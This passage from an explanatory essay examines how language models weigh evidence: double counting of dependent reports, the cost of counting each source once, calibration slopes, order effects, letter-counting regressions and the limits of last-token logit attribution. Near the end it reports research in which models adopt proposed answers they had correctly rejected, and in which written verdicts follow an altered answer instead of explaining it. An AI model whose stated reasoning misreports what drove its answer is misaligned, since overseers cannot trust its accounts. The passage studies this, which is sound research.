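Opus and Sol also depended on having the numbers. When Shao and colleagues repeated 998 problems with the dependence described only in words, Opus came within 0.001 of the full-information answer 319 times and Sol 435 times, whereas both had done so every time with the numbers. Without the numbers, they couldn't calculate that answer exactly, so these misses aren't necessarily errors in reasoning. But the near-perfect weights show that Opus and Sol can apply a probability model they are given, which is easier than judging how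 far real reports depend on each other.

### When counting each source once does harm

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told it to use only the earliest report from each source. This is right when a source's reports are fully dependent. When they are independent, the later reports carry as much evidence as the first, and the instruction discards four of the six.

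Suppose the prior is even and all six independent reports say "yes". The correct probability of "yes" is 97.6%, but counting only each source's first report, as the instruction requires, gives 77.5%. The instruction can also reverse the answer. If each source's first report says "no" and its other two say "yes", the correct probability is 77.5%, but following the instruction gives 22.5%.

Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems with independent reports. Their average squared distance from the correct probability rose from almost zero to 0.044. A forecaster who always gave the correct probability would still have an average squared error of 0.133 against the true answers, so the instruction added about a third to the unavoidable error.

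The next table shows how the instruction changed the squared distance from the correct probability. A positive number means that the answers got worse.

| Dependence | Model that starts out correct and obeys | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.0441 | +0.0295 |
| 0.3 | +0.0230 | +0.0066 |
| 0.6 | +0.0123 | −0.0095 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.0302 |

Haiku benefited when the reports were strongly dependent, because double counting them hurt its answers more than discarding evidence did. With independent reports, Luna improved by 0.014 although it rarely followed the instruction. Only 165 of its 744 answers matched the rule, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the prior.

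### Real findings and the order of evidence

Outside such puzzles, nobody can calculate the exact weight of a report. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, instead compare the weight models give to evidence with how the hypotheses turned out. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 related experimental results in sequence, and after each one it gives a probability for the hypothesis. The change in its log-odds is the weight it gave to the latest result.

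As in forensic calibration, a weight of 10 decibans should mean that the odds of the hypothesis being true are ten times higher. Igoe and colleagues measure this with a slope that is 1 for correctly sized weights and lower for weights that are too large. Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3-30B, answering without reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. A version trained to give accurate probabilities reached 0.89. Another trained version, a classifier, had the most accurate final probabilities but a slope of only 0.41. As in the voice comparisons, accurate final probabilities didn't guarantee correct weights.

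One test of additivity showed the models a supporting and a refuting result separately and then together. For the untrained Qwen3, the weight of the pair differed from the sum of the two weights by 7.5 decibans, a factor of nearly 6 in the odds. Training reduced the difference to 4.2 decibans for the classifier and to less than 1 for the versions that state a probability in words. Such a difference isn't always a mistake, since the weights of dependent results need not add. But the order of the results should not affect the total, and the classifier favoured earlier results by about 1 deciban.

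Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a different effect of order. They measured how probable a model considered various answers to a problem, then had a user or a tool propose one. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. They describe the log-odds of the proposed answer over another as

log-odds afterwards = k × log-odds before + weight of the message

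Bayes' rule gives the prior log-odds a weight, k, of 1. In nine models doing arithmetic, k was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models kept only part of their earlier preference after each message.

Suppose k is 0.4 and a model starts undecided. A message with a weight of +2 followed by one with a weight of −2 leaves the log-odds at 0.4 × 2 − 2 = −1.2. Reversing the order gives +1.2. The final log-odds are still a sum, but each message's contribution shrinks whenever another arrives. Kawada and Kellis confirmed that order mattered in this way and that a second message agreeing with the first added less than the first had.

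By contrast, Bigelow and colleagues' equation still gives the prior log-odds full weight after 128 examples. The tasks differ in that a worked example demonstrates a pattern, while a message proposes an answer. No single rule for combining evidence seems to cover both tasks.

Kawada and Kellis also found that a model may assess evidence correctly without using the assessment. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. Testing such a model's ability to check answers would reveal little about what determined its final choice.

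### Counting letters with and without reasoning

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) used a task in which every item should count equally. A model sees one letter per turn and decides which of two target letters appeared more often. In the standard version, the sequence has 22 of one letter and 18 of the other. After the last letter, the model either answers immediately or writes out its reasoning first.

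For each of seven models, the researchers fitted a regression to the final difference between the scores of the two possible answers:

final score difference = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

Each x is +1 or −1, depending on which target letter appears at that position. The weight w therefore measures how much a letter there moved the answer.

When the models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the largest weights. The first letter had a small extra weight, and most of the other letters had little weight. These direct answers were about as good as guesses. Reasoning made the answers much better and the weights nearly equal.

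We can't tell from equal weights how a model reached its answer. Suppose it always ended with log-odds of 8 in favour of the correct letter. The difference between the counts is always 4, so its log-odds would be twice the signed difference, and the regression would give every letter a weight of about 2. Any method that reliably found the correct answer would produce the same pattern. We can't learn about the evidence from the size of the weights either, because someone who has seen the whole sequence can be certain of the answer, which corresponds to infinite log-odds.

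Practice with feedback didn't improve the weights. The researchers had the models play ten games in one conversation, answering directly and learning each time whether they were right. As they played, the models became more confident but gave the correct answer less probability, and they gave more weight to the last letter.

The researchers also recorded attention in four of the models, using heads that attend mainly to the letters. When the model answered, these heads attended mostly to the first and last letters, whether or not the model had reasoned first. In selected examples of reasoning, attention moved through the sequence in order as the model wrote out counts. At the final step, attention went partly to those counts and to the written conclusion.

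Xue and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning builds a count that direct answers lack. They acknowledge that the count might already exist inside the model after the last letter, and that reasoning might only make it easier to use. High attention to the written counts doesn't prove that they influence the answer. A better test would be to alter the counts and check whether the answer changes to match. The models use at most 12 billion parameters per token, so much larger ones might count correctly without reasoning.

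### What a split at the last token leaves out

Direct logit attribution covers only the position where the model produces its answer. A reasoning model may have written hundreds of tokens by then. If its reasoning ends "E: 22, H: 18, so the answer is E", a head that copies "E" from this sentence could get the largest term. The terms would still add up to the log-odds of "E" over "H", but the components that counted the letters at earlier steps would have no terms.

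Removing a letter from the prompt may hardly change the answer if the written reasoning stays in place, because that reasoning still gives a count of 22. Measuring the letter's total effect requires having the model reason again from the altered prompt many times, since models usually choose their words partly at random.

That randomness also makes the log-odds at the last token differ from the model's overall tendency to give an answer. Suppose 90% of its reasoning runs conclude that the answer is "E", after which the log-odds of "E" are +9. The other 10% conclude that it is "H", after which the log-odds of "E" are −9. The model then answers "E" about 90% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2.2. No single run has a log-odds near 2.2, and the average over the runs is 7.2. Splitting the +9 into contributions explains why the model sticks to the conclusion it has written, while its uncertainty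 about the letters shows up in which conclusion it writes.

If we instead split the logits at every written token, the resulting log-odds wouldn't add up to the log-odds of "E" over "H". Each token involves a different choice, such as whether to write "22" or "21", or whether to stop or check again.

A model's written reasoning may also fail to explain its answer. Kawada and Kellis found that when they changed a model's answer by altering its internal activity, the model's stated verdict on the proposed answer could change afterwards to match. In such cases, the verdict is a result of the answer, even though it reads like a reason for it.

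### Input weights and component terms

Regression weights and direct logit attribution can both produce a list of numbers on the log-odds scale, but the numbers measure different things.

| | Regression weight of an input item | Term of a component |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to | A letter, report or example | A head or MLP layer |
| Comes from | Many varied inputs | One run |
| Includes effects through later steps | Yes, if the model recomputes them | No |
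| Adds up to the log-odds | Usually only approximately | Exactly, with the final scale fixed |
| Locates the effect inside the model | No | At the last step only |

An input item is a definite observation, so researchers can compare its weight with a correct value, as they did with Opus's weight of 1.700 and the exact value of 1.702. A head's term has no correct value until someone works out which observation it represents. Regression weights can also measure causal influence when researchers assign the items at random, as in the letter task.

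However, a regression weight is an average over many inputs and may not describe the one we want to explain. For instance, when a source's third report is "yes", that report is worth much less after two "yes" reports than after a "yes" and a "no", and a regression with one weight per report would average these cases. Shao and colleagues avoided this by treating each source as a single item, which they could do because they knew which reports came from the same source.

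The two methods could work together on the letter task. The regression showed that direct answers depended mainly on the last few letters. Component terms could then help identify the heads that carry information about those letters to the answer, but a list of heads alone wouldn't show that the middle of the sequence had little effect.
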